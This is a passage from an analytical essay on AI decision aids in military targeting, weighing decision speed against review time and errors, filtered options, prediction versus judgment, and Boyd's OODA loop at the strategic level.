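Amoroso and colleagues separate two reasons for haste. The situation can leave little time, as when a nuclear missile will land within 30 minutes of launch, or commanders can expect people to keep up with the software. The second is much harder to justify, because a building that will still be there tomorrow rarely has to be bombed within a minute. RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) gives an example of this second kind. It quotes the think tank's AI specialist Noah Sylvia, who said that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

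Software may not save much time even when a deadline is real. Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning hope that quicker detection would give leaders more time to think. But a system that is right in almost every test could still produce a false alarm, and acting on it could start a nuclear war. Somebody would therefore have to check each warning, which could take as much time as the software had saved, or more if nobody could tell how the system reached its conclusion.

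The best historical evidence for slowing down comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when British officers led some shifts in the main air operations center. According to a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, recounted in Artificial Bureaucracy, they stopped to reconsider risks where American leaders pressed ahead. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. But they also worked under stricter rules of engagement, and without knowing how many targets each shift struck, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from taking more time.

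### More mistakes from a more accurate tool

A decision aid can become more accurate and still lead to more mistaken strikes. If a staff acts on 100 recommendations and 10 percent are wrong, it makes 10 mistakes. If a better tool cuts the error rate to 5 percent but the staff acts on 1,000 recommendations, it makes 50 mistakes. The error rate would have to fall to 1 percent to keep the number at 10.

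Shorter reviews make this worse. Suppose, as a further guess, that reviewers catch 80% of mistakes when they have 48 minutes and 50% when they have 4.8. Then 2 of the original 10 mistakes would get through, compared with 25 of the 50.

Supporters can fairly answer the first calculation by pointing out that if the war requires 1,000 strikes, the old process would have made 100 mistakes, 50 more than the new tool. The larger number of mistakes counts against the aid only if many of the extra 900 strikes weren't worth making, so the argument about errors depends heavily on the one about where to stop. The severity of each mistake also matters. The bombing of the Chinese embassy was a single error in a long air campaign, but it caused a diplomatic crisis with a country that was not in the war.

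A simple percentage may also conceal how errors repeat. Feldstein worries that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, one design flaw can cause outsized problems. A flawed program can repeat everywhere a mistake that an analyst would make once, such as misreading an image. Marijan similarly argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster targeting decisions let mistakes spread faster.

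Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. He fears that AI will speed up these errors if it just copies what militaries already do. He worries more that nobody will check the results afterward than about whether a person or a machine made the decision. This seems right, and it would also apply to a headquarters that didn't use AI.

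The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is a military one. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine whether speed and scale, together with the systems' errors and people's biases, could lead to violations of that duty. Amoroso and colleagues say that a large increase in the number of targets does not break the law by itself, but they object when human approval becomes a formality. In their view, the people who decide must be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true and what acting on them would probably do.

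That last requirement comes close to a strategic test, but the legal and strategic arguments are separate. An unlawful strike is wrong even if it helps win the war, and a campaign of lawful strikes can still fail.

### Options that never reach the commander

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries about the options that software removes before anyone reviews its recommendation. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft are running low on fuel when the software highlights one building. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but doesn't see the other buildings the software considered and discarded.

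Talbert distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which people see evidence against a recommendation and accept it anyway. Telling officers to be more skeptical may help with automation bias, but it does much less for an officer who has never seen the alternatives. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

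In a training exercise, Talbert helped play the enemy force, which used AI to watch hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's footage low and directed attention to better matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the video only after another sensor suggested the man had left, and recognized him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof. It shows how an enemy who learns what the software looks for could hide from it, and how staff who trusted the ranking would have no reason to review the low-ranked footage.

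This kind of filtering is hard to avoid, because nobody can read everything that tools like those in DASH-2 produce. The strategic danger is greatest when the missing option is a different type from those listed. Software that recommends targets will list buildings to strike, but it usually won't include the option of waiting a week to see whether the enemy wants to talk. The notes to ChinaTalk's *Iran*, a podcast episode on the war, describe the worry as industrial-scale target banks "without a theory of victory".

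Some critics conclude that fast targeting leaves less time for diplomacy. An opponent needs time to notice a strike, debate it and respond, and its leaders may need several days to agree on an offer. If hundreds of strikes land in the meantime, the offer may be out of date when it arrives, or the leaders who made it may be dead. Talbert comes close to this argument by warning that AI recommendations can lead to strikes a commander would otherwise have skipped, so that "speed substitutes for restraint".

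This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Talbert gives no case in which negotiations failed because a targeting process was too fast. Heavy early losses might also lead an opponent to negotiate sooner. And a government that wants to negotiate can order a pause regardless of what software its air force uses.

### Whether speed is to blame

Defenders of decision aids can reply that most of these harms come from a bad measure and from having no rule for when to stop. In the invented campaign, the same aid helped the commander who stopped at 300 and hurt the one who chased the count. On this view, the government should change the measure and keep the software.

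Several of the critics would accept much of this. Talbert calls the triage trap an institutional problem, agrees that machines may need to act faster than people in missile defense, and complains mainly that "every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". Shanahan would like AI to give targeting staff more time for review, and thinks it could warn them when a public map shows a school at a target's location. He also points out that people make many mistakes, and that only data comparing people, machines, and the two working together can settle which is best.

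Given this reply, the argument that effort follows the score is not an objection to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor neglects quality because of the bonus, whatever the tools. As a remedy, they suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, and rewarding only the first for output. Talbert independently proposes something similar for targeting, that the person who finds a target should not authorize the strike. This arrangement needs more staff and adds some delay. It would also fail if the person authorizing strikes had to keep up with the person finding targets.

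The triage trap is still a problem, but it has little to do with speed, because slow software that showed only one option would also cause it. Talbert's other proposals mostly change the screen and the procedure. An analyst would record a first judgment before seeing the software's confidence level, and would explain in a sentence why the target qualified. Questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert admits that tired people under pressure could go through all of these steps without thinking.

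Even with a better measure of success, the problems with review time and errors remain whenever the number of recommendations grows faster than the capacity to check them. A commander could hire more reviewers, limit how many recommendations reach them each day, or use software to help with the checking. The first two options give up some of the labor savings or output that made the aid attractive. The third might work well if the checking software doesn't rely on the same outdated database as the software that found the target.

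Diminishing value remains a problem even for a commander with the right rule, because information about effects arrives late. In the invented campaign, the commander might plan to stop as soon as further strikes no longer improve the net result, but the staff needs three days to find out what the strikes have achieved. At 20 strikes a day, the staff learns that 300 was enough after 360 strikes, and the net result is 864, slightly below the best possible 900. At 100 strikes a day, the staff learns this after 600 strikes, and the net result is zero.

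The harm in this case comes from striking much faster than the staff can learn, even though nobody is trying to raise a count. The same thing happens with diplomacy if the information that arrives late is the enemy's offer. A commander can reduce the problem by planning pauses, for example by waiting three days for the assessment after 250 strikes. The enemy would use those days to repair and hide things, so pausing has a real military disadvantage. It would also make the headquarters look slower in any monthly report on cycle time.

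## The case that judgment and policy, not the tool, decide the result

Supporters of faster decisions and critics of measuring success by counting disagree about how decision aids affect a war, but both think the effect is large. Other writers doubt this. They expect the result to depend mostly on leaders' goals and on how well the people using the software understand the situation.

### Cheap prediction, expensive judgment

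The theory behind this view comes from Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto professor who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who served in the Kosovo war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that good data and clear judgment become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

*Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay by Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond roughly to the four steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Software can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

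An invented example shows why better prediction makes judgment matter more. A government is considering a type of raid that succeeds half the time. It values success at 10 units and thinks it would lose 20 if the raid failed, so a raid is worth −5 on average and the government doesn't launch it. Then it gets software that forecasts a raid's result correctly nine times out of ten. When the forecast is favorable, a raid seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the government goes ahead.

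But suppose the government has underestimated the harm from a failed raid, which would actually start a wider war and cause a loss of 120. A raid with a favorable forecast is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3. Without the software, this mistake would have done no harm because the government would not have raided, so the accurate forecast has made it worse off.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether there is plenty of reliable data and whether people can clearly define what they want.

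| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Software does well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and software work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Missile defense seems to meet both conditions, since radar supplies the data and everyone on the ship wants to stop the missile. The DASH experiments, in which the organizers supplied the commander's intent, also came fairly close, so the software's success there is unsurprising on this theory. The bombing of the Chinese embassy belongs in the top right box because the aim was clear but the data were bad.

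The same conditions affect who makes the decisions. If a commander can specify in advance what to do in each case, software can apply that one judgment thousands of times, and control becomes more centralized. If the right choice depends on local details, people lower in the chain of command have to make a new judgment for each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to be common in war. A junior officer would need to understand the politics of a strike, question the data behind it and sometimes repair the software. This extra work could offset some of the labor savings that made Maven famous.

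Once software is good at solving a problem, an intelligent opponent will try to change the problem, for example by corrupting the data or presenting more morally controversial targets. War on the Rocks (2026) summarizes open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew the blue team's strikes away from the real threats. The blue team lost about half its forces.

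Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, which is almost the opposite of what Hegseth expects. They saw an early sign of this in Ukraine, where they thought AI was prolonging the war by helping the defenders resist. But a long war was much better for Ukraine than a quick defeat, so the length of a war is a poor guide to whether AI helped.

The theory is weakest when judgment is very difficult. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, which Goldfarb wrote with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, finds that prediction and judgment complement each other only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". A staff with better forecasts may not try to work out what each outcome would mean if doing so is too hard.

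It also predates ChatGPT. A language model will now list and rank war aims on request, so it is no longer convincing to say that software can't produce anything resembling judgment. A better reason to leave the choice to people is that war aims express what a government wants, and somebody has to answer for them.

### Aims that force cannot achieve

A blunter version of the argument is that faster targeting won't help if force can't achieve the aims leaders have chosen for a war. Goldfarb and Lindsay come close to this in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, writing that "artificial intelligence cannot offset natural stupidity". Their example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russian leaders failed to plan for determined resistance, and more efficient resupply could not have made up for that. Goldfarb and Lindsay don't think better data would have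 saved the plan either, because they blame the failure more on the insularity of Russia's leadership.

American history offers some support for this view. The United States had overwhelming firepower in all the wars O'Connor compares, but he contrasts the fairly quick successes in Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War with Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where objectives often shifted. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed, although Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, traces the mistaken strikes there to the Air Force's obsession with tempo.

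This argument is too easy to make after a defeat. Any lost war can look like one with unreachable aims, and shifting objectives may be a result of failure, since governments often change their aims once the original ones look out of reach. A fair test would need a written account from before the war of how force was supposed to achieve the aim. The argument should also apply to victories. If policy decides the result, a successful war fought with Maven is not much evidence for Maven.

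Most aims are also neither impossible nor certain to be achieved. Suppose a government has a 30 percent chance of achieving its aim with a slow staff and a 40 percent chance with a staff that software has made faster. It will probably fail either way, mainly because it chose such a difficult aim, but the software still improves its chances enough to be worth having.

### Plans without priorities

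Military planners have faced a smaller version of this problem. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how Denzel and other planners at U.S. Forces Japan used language models for real campaign planning. They worked mostly on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven.

The software was very good at organizing guidance and drafting a coherent plan. Denzel, a Marine Corps officer, thinks this coherence makes such plans dangerous. They tend to give objectives equal weight, balance the lines of effort and list every task. But a commander with limited forces needs to know which objective to sacrifice when two conflict, and a balanced plan doesn't show which one.

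In Denzel's view, more data would not settle how important an objective is, because someone with authority has to decide that. When drafting was slow, planners had to spend time on the hard issues. Now a staff can have a polished plan before anyone has faced those issues, and Denzel has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision.

The planners found a good use for the models' speed. U.S. Forces Japan is responsible for military readiness, managing the alliance, and carrying out policy and diplomacy, often all at once. The models produced one tidy account after another of the command's purpose, but each favored one role at the expense of another. Because a new version took almost no time, the planners could compare where the accounts failed. They concluded that no single account would work and recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own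 missions and functions.

This was probably a useful discovery, though it fits awkwardly with Denzel's advice that a campaign should serve one dominant purpose. Denzel replies that the commander could still set priorities within each role. The evidence is one participant's account, with no comparison staff working without AI and no measure of whether the resulting plan was better. Other planners seem to share the worry. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026) describes unease among practitioners whose plans still lack a shared sense of direction, despite better tools, a higher tempo and more data.

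### Software for thinking longer

Denzel wants staffs to spend the time that AI saves on finding the choices that need a commander's judgment. They would show the commander several ways of framing the problem and explain where each one fails.

In the example of the river with four bridges, a staff could ask for three plans based on different assumptions: that the army on the far bank needs its supplies, that it can live off the land, or that its government is ready to negotiate. Destroying the bridges might be a good idea under the first assumption, pointless under the second and harmful under the third. The commander would then know what to find out before ordering the strike, which a list of 300 ways to destroy a bridge wouldn't reveal.

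According to RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the most important effect of AI on nuclear strategy is helping people "think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining". Such reflection makes much more sense for a government deciding whether to start a war, or a staff choosing what next month's strikes are meant to achieve, than for a destroyer crew facing an incoming missile.

Whether people would use the time this way is less clear. *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff's US Army War College monograph, describes commanders and staffs spending less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also describes people moving to higher-level strategic choices, but qualifies this with "in a perfect world". The Air Force team in the MASH experiment used its spare time to issue more taskings.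 A commander who wants staff to reflect will probably have to order it and accept lower output.

An aid for reflection would also be harder to score. If officials counted framings, software could easily supply dozens that differed only in wording. Recording how often comparing framings led a commander to change or abandon a plan would be more informative, though a staff could learn to produce that result too.

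### How cheap options can change the aims

Leaders may choose different policies when they have different tools, which would make it less reassuring to say that policy decides the result. A government that can strike a thousand targets in a day might attempt a war it would have rejected if its staff could manage only fifty.

In the invented example, a government that never raided began raiding half the time once its forecasts improved. Goldfarb's own work in economics supports the general point. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) shows that prediction lets people take riskier decisions, which could also make outcomes more varied. That is a bigger problem for a government that fights one large war every decade than for a company that makes thousands of small bets, because the government can't rely on its results averaging out.

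The closest evidence concerns drones, which let states use force without endangering pilots. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent, but that drone operations are less likely to escalate than similar operations with crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this argument in "comparative wargames", which present players with similar crises but vary the equipment. A likely reason for the restraint is that losing a machine angers a government less than losing a pilot does.

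Only half of this seems to carry over to decision aids. If software makes strikes easier to plan, leaders may well order them more often. But the software doesn't change who is in the cockpit or make the country under attack less angry about its dead, so there is less reason to expect the restraint that came with drones.

Research on autonomous weapons is more cautious. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that such weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic costs or increasing the political benefits of fighting, but that none of these effects is guaranteed. Robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention. The first mechanism, a better chance of success, is the most relevant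 to decision aids. It requires only that leaders believe their chances have improved, and a leader who mistakes a high strike count for progress could easily believe that.

Leaders may also ask software directly whether to fight. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) think that AI will soon contribute directly to such decisions. They cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested systems for anticipating an adversary's aggression. They worry that leaders will mistake the software's fluent text for careful reasoning and defer to it.

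Software used at lower levels can also influence aims by filtering the options leaders see, which worries Talbert. According to an article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the line between machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly blurred. A president who chooses among three options exercises judgment, but the person or software that wrote the list has already made part of the choice.

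Leaders can still say no, so they remain responsible for the wars they start. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that a decision aid is neutral. An evaluation that takes the war's aims as given would miss any effect the aid had on the choice of those aims. That effect could be larger than the aid's effect on targeting, though the evidence for it is so far indirect.

### The disputed questions of fact

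Some of the disagreement is about who deserves the blame for a failed war, which no experiment can settle. Four other questions depend on evidence:

1. Does the argument from Boyd's decision loop apply to strategy? Annett thinks that committing first can close off an opponent's options. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the opponent to respond by changing the kind of war it fights, which could make an advantage in speed much less useful.
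2. Do more strikes bring the end state nearer? Supporters of speed expect them to, at least against a strong enemy. Critics expect the gains to shrink and eventually turn into losses. If policy decides the result, the answer should vary with the aim, so that the same number of strikes helps in one war and achieves nothing in another.
3. Do the people who use these aids still judge? Everyone who trusts human judgment to keep the software in its place needs the answer to be yes. If tired officers approve whatever appears on the screen, their judgment has little influence on the result.
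4. Does AI advice make crises worse? CIGI's *AI at War* warns that faster decisions could leave less time for deliberation and make escalation more likely. Researchers at RAND examined six ways in which AI might contribute to a war and concluded that it probably won't cause one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats.

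## Whether Boyd's decision loop applies to strategy

John Boyd got the idea for the OODA loop from air combat. He flew fighters briefly at the end of the Korean War and then taught at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. There he bet any challenger $40 that he could start with them behind him and be in position to shoot them down within 40 seconds. His biographer Grant Hammond writes that Boyd never lost. Boyd later worked on aircraft design and argued that a fighter needed "fast transients", the ability to gain or lose energy and change maneuver sooner than its opponent. For example, a pilot who brakes and turns sharply can make a pursuer overshoot, and by the time the pursuer reacts to the turn, the pilot has moved on to another maneuver.

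After retiring in 1975, Boyd studied military history and built a general theory of conflict, which he presented in briefings and rarely published. He wrote the essay "Destruction and Creation" in 1976. His main briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours, and his last, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", dates from 1995. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of the slides, Boyd compared the dogfights over Korea with Germany's defeat of France in 1940. He thought the winners in both changed the situation faster than the losers could make sense of it, which he called operating inside the opponent's loop.

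People usually draw the loop as four steps in a circle. Boyd still described it that way in 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on his associate Chet Richards's website, Slightly East of New. For the 1995 briefing, he drew a fuller version in which the results of decisions and actions feed back into what people observe, and orientation directly influences the other three steps.

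Orientation is the picture of the world that a person brings to new information. Boyd thought it came from heredity, culture, past experience and unfolding events, and he called it the most important part of the loop. A staff that expects an attack in the north will probably read a column of trucks there as the start of the attack. A staff that suspects a trick may read the same trucks as decoys. A faster satellite feed would let both staffs see the trucks sooner, but neither could tell from it which reading was right.

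Boyd was also suspicious of technical fixes. He complained that the armed forces responded to failures, such as the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, with more sensors, computers and displays. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they could act together with very few orders. This also makes a force faster, but it takes years of training.

### Three claims about speed

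People who cite Boyd often combine three claims that need different evidence.

One argument for faster decisions is that some actions have a deadline, such as striking a mobile launcher before it drives off after firing. The benefit comes from meeting that deadline and doesn't depend on the enemy's state of mind or on Boyd's theory.

Another claim, Boyd's main idea about tempo, is that a force gains an advantage from relative speed, by acting faster than the enemy can adjust. Suppose an enemy division needs six hours to notice a new line of attack and move its reserves. A force that changes direction every eight hours will meet those reserves each time. If it changes direction every five hours, the reserves will keep arriving at the wrong place. Cutting the five hours to five minutes would add much less, because the enemy is already too late and the attacker's own tanks can't turn around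 that quickly.

The last claim is that understanding the situation better than the enemy does is an advantage. A slow force that understands the situation well may beat a fast one that understands it badly. Boyd connected understanding with speed because people who share a sound understanding need less discussion before they act. But acting quickly doesn't give anyone that understanding.

In his slides, Boyd also held that every level of war, from platoon to theater, has its own cycle, and that the cycle gets longer toward the top because there is more to consider. The fast rhythm of the lower levels should fit inside the slower rhythm of the higher ones. In his summary chart, the loop appears under tactics and "grand tactics", which is roughly the operational level. The entries for grand strategy and the national goal don't mention the loop and instead cover attracting uncommitted countries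 and ending the war on favorable terms without creating the conditions for another.

Boyd's own view is not fully settled. His strategic aim was to leave the enemy unable to adapt, and his 1995 briefing described loops as necessary for coping with any changing reality. But Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, concludes that Boyd did not design the loop as a complete theory of victory at the strategic level. That seems right, so people who want to use it as one have to supply their own argument.

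### The argument for compressing the loop with AI

The argument starts with drones and satellites, which collect far more data than people can look at, so human attention has become the slowest part of observing and orienting. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary by Michael Raska of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, says AI can check in seconds drone footage that would take people hours. Software can then compare options, and automated systems can carry out the chosen one. If only one side removes the human delays, the other will always be responding to the previous move.

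Raska expects this to lead, over the next two decades, to "super-OODA loops", in which AI does much of the observing and orienting, and autonomous or partly autonomous systems increasingly do the deciding and acting. The examples are intercepting hypersonic missiles under preset rules and flying squadrons of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate among themselves. The software would then no longer be a decision aid, because people would set the mission and its limits beforehand rather than decide on each action.

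Three months later, Raska (2025) was more cautious in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. He explained that "super" was not meant as praise and that the idea was still largely theoretical. He also warned of a "digital fog of war", in which commanders can't tell how far to trust a picture assembled by several AI systems.

A better argument for speed is that slow decisions rest on old information.

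In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) write about contests over what people believe, and point out that opinions and rumors keep changing while a headquarters works through its decision cycle. A staff that needs three days to respond to a rumor may answer one that people have already forgotten. A faster cycle would let the staff check the situation more often, so speed improves understanding in such contests. But Murray and colleagues don't treat speed as enough. They want decisions to stay synchronized with the situation, and a headquarters can fail at that by moving too slowly or by relying on a single early look.

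### Timing and the enemy's reaction

One objection is that timing matters more than speed. Daniels argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) that a force may do better by waiting until its advantage over the enemy is greatest. In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the Canadian officer Alastair Luft borrows two methods from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A fighter can move slowly until the opponent gets used to the pace, then strike suddenly. Or the fighter can start quickly, force the opponent to commit, and delay the final blow until the opponent is out of position. Both methods depend on changing speed, which a force cannot do if it always moves as fast as it can.

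Boyd wanted a force to act more irregularly as well as more quickly, because an enemy can learn to predict a steady rhythm. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* reports that he came to regard "quickness" as the crucial factor, and that many people confuse it with raw speed. Quickness depends on how the opposing sides' decision loops interact.

Supporters of AI reasonably reply that speed gives commanders the option to act quickly without taking away the option to wait. This holds as long as commanders are free to wait, but monthly reports on cycle time discourage waiting.

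A related objection is that a force can act again before its earlier actions have taken effect. Daniels warns of a side going through its loop so quickly that it loses touch with the adversary's. Suppose a commander stages a false attack in the south to draw the enemy's reserves away from the north, and the enemy needs six hours to notice and move. If the real attack starts after one hour, every step has happened ahead of schedule, but the trick fails because the reserves are still in the north. A planning aid could easily avoid this mistake if its developers had included the enemy's reaction time, but an aid judged on speed alone would score higher for making it.

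The problem is harder in strategy because the purpose may change from confusing the enemy to reaching an agreement. Boyd wanted to produce uncertainty, mistrust and eventually panic, which *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) treats as degrees of collapse. Confusion makes an army easier to beat, but a government that wants the enemy to accept terms needs someone on the other side who can understand the offer, decide on it and make the troops obey. Breaking up the enemy's command may win the battle but leave nobody able to negotiate and enforce an end to the war.

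Boyd thought a quick enemy collapse would avoid widespread destruction and make the enemy's regime look unfit to govern, so that generous terms could then be the basis for a lasting peace. That is plausible when an army collapses completely and the winner can deal with a new government, but much less so when the war is about changing an intact government's mind.

### Repeating a wrong picture faster

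Speed also worsens the consequences of a wrong orientation. *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026), an essay by the psychologist Brandt Smith in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical unit whose targeting software finds a real pattern in the enemy's behavior. The first strikes succeed, so people trust the process and ask fewer questions. When the enemy changes its habits, the software keeps producing confident recommendations, and the analysts adjust its thresholds and collect more data without asking whether the pattern still exists.

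Smith illustrates this with a simple simulation in which agents learn a successful strategy and keep using it after the environment changes. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real units make this mistake.

The scale of the harm is roughly the number of decisions per day multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice the error. A staff that acts on 10 recommendations a day and takes 20 days to notice makes 200 decisions based on the error. If an AI aid raises the rate to 1,000 a day, the staff must notice within five hours to keep the number at about 200. The staff could notice that quickly if the evidence arrives quickly, for instance if repeated strikes hit empty buildings. This is much less likely if the strikes hit their intended targets and the mistake was thinking those targets mattered.

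New data may not expose the error either. An AI-defense expert whom Raska interviewed described a cycle in which analysts point their sensors at what they have already studied, and study what they already believe they need to know. A fast system can repeat this cycle many times without collecting data on anything new.

AI can help break the circle as well as speed it up. Smith proposes a check that starts when things are going well, before the unit increases its speed or gives the software more autonomy. The staff must write down its current picture, state at least one competing picture, and say what evidence would show each to be wrong. Smith suggests using AI to produce the competing pictures. A slow human staff can also hold a wrong belief for months, and software that generates arguments against that belief every morning might be an improvement.

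Johnson is more doubtful that machines can help at this point. He argues that people can reason from incomplete evidence to the best explanation in a way that software trained on past data can't. But he wrote in 2022, and language models have since become far better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. His other argument, which has held up better, concerns when a state should make peace instead of escalating and which interests are worth soldiers' lives. These are questions of judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, so better software would not settle them.

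### 1,440 turns before the first result

Political results take time, which is the most serious difficulty for a fast loop at the strategic level. Sanctions, bombing or the loss of a city may affect a government's willingness to fight only after its leaders have argued, tested their options and counted their supplies.

If the political effect of a decision takes 60 days to become visible, a headquarters that completes one loop every hour will complete 1,440 loops (24 × 60) before it learns the political result of the first. A headquarters that completes one loop a day will complete 60. If both began with the same mistaken idea of what would make the enemy give in, the faster one will have acted on it 24 times as often.

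A headquarters that decides in an hour learns the result hardly any sooner than one that takes a day. The full strategic loop is the time to decide plus the time for the result to appear. If the result takes 60 days to appear, the loop lasts 1,464 hours with a one-day decision and 1,441 hours with a one-hour decision. Deciding 24 times faster therefore shortens the loop by less than 2 percent. In a 180-day campaign, either headquarters could make about two corrections and see the effect of each.

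The number of turns taken before the first result is only part of the problem on day 60. That result arrives mixed with the early effects of later decisions, so it is hard to tell which decision caused what. Even if the staff changes course, most of the results over the next 60 days will still come from the 1,440 earlier turns. An impatient commander may decide that the correction has failed and change course again, a common mistake in experiments with delayed feedback.

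If damage reports take three days, a commander could plan a short pause to wait for them. A 60-day pause would give the enemy time to rebuild much of what it had lost, so the headquarters has to keep acting without knowing whether its strategy is right. The sensible response is to choose the first direction more carefully and avoid irreversible actions.

Defenders of fast loops can fairly object that the illustration leaves out earlier feedback. Hourly turns are useful if each one lets the staff respond to something they can see within the hour, such as whether a launcher is still there. A political effect may also have early signs, like desertions, arguments among the enemy's leaders or a quiet message through a third country. If a reliable sign appears after five days, the headquarters completes 120 turns before it learns about the political effect, rather than 1,440. AI could be very useful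 in finding such signs, but somebody has to show that they predict the political result. Otherwise, the staff will again be correcting its course by a number that doesn't measure progress.

A war may also end before the delay matters. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940, before French leaders could learn from their mistakes. Boyd's table of blitzkrieg results lists France among the successes, along with Poland in 1939 and the first advance into Russia in 1941. The failures include Russia the following winter and the Ardennes in 1944–45. Germany repeatedly acted faster than its opponents could adjust but still lost the war, because the Soviet Union survived long enough to adapt.

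Boyd's list of guerrilla wars supports the same conclusion. The winners include the Chinese communists, who fought from 1927 to 1949, and the Algerian rebels, who fought from 1954 to 1962. Their small bands often moved quickly, but their campaigns lasted for years and depended on winning popular support. For two of the guerrillas' defeats, in Malaya and in the Philippines after 1946, Boyd noted that the government had taken particular care to avoid casualties and protect the population. That restraint would have lowered the government's score if it had been judged by the number of targets struck.

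### Fast tasks for machines, interpretation for people

Defenders of the loop reply more broadly that the critics are attacking a caricature. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, say he understood that relative tempo matters more than simply acting faster. This is a good defense of Boyd, but it doesn't help those who use his name to argue that the fastest software will win, because it concedes most of the critics' objections.

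Greenwood and Hoffman would change the loop for strategy. They think strategy is less about deciding fast than about finding the right problem, and that it involves allies, staffs and specialists rather than a single pilot. Their version has four parts: discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring. They treat a decision as a hypothesis that certain actions will lead to a desired result. The staff then has to keep testing whether the strategy is working, which they call the hardest question in war. They warn that bogus measures can keep the staff from finding out.

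Another reply is to divide the work between people and machines. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) gives machines the tasks that depend on speed, such as watching the situation and carrying out orders. People set the aims and limits, interpret the situation, supervise the machines and decide whether to use force. The paper opposes handing that last decision to software, even to gain speed, because nobody would then be accountable for it.

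This fits Boyd's idea of fast cycles inside slower ones and is probably the strongest case for AI. An air-defense crew could work in seconds while the theater staff reconsidered its assumptions every week. But the division between human and machine work is least clear at orientation. Murray and colleagues reserve interpretation for people, yet their model also lets machines do much of the orienting, faster than any person could. That again raises Talbert's worry about what the software filters out.

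Johnson also argues that tactical decisions can have strategic effects, so using AI only for tactical decisions would not confine its consequences to that level. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, began with an error in locating one target. A fast tactical loop can therefore draw a government into a crisis before the slower strategic loop has completed one cycle. Limits set in advance, such as requiring senior approval for any target near a foreign embassy, would help, but only against dangers that someone has foreseen.

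### Where each claim holds

The case for acting sooner is strongest at the tactical level, where missiles and moving targets impose deadlines. It sometimes holds for a campaign, as when General Franks had to wait days to strike targets that had become urgent. In strategy it holds mainly when a first move is hard to reverse. Russia seized Crimea in a few weeks in 2014, and Ukraine could then retake it only with heavy losses. Annett's argument about closing off an opponent's options fits cases like this. But the seizure also turned Ukraine further toward the West over the following years, the kind of response Goldfarb and Lindsay expect from an opponent after an early defeat.

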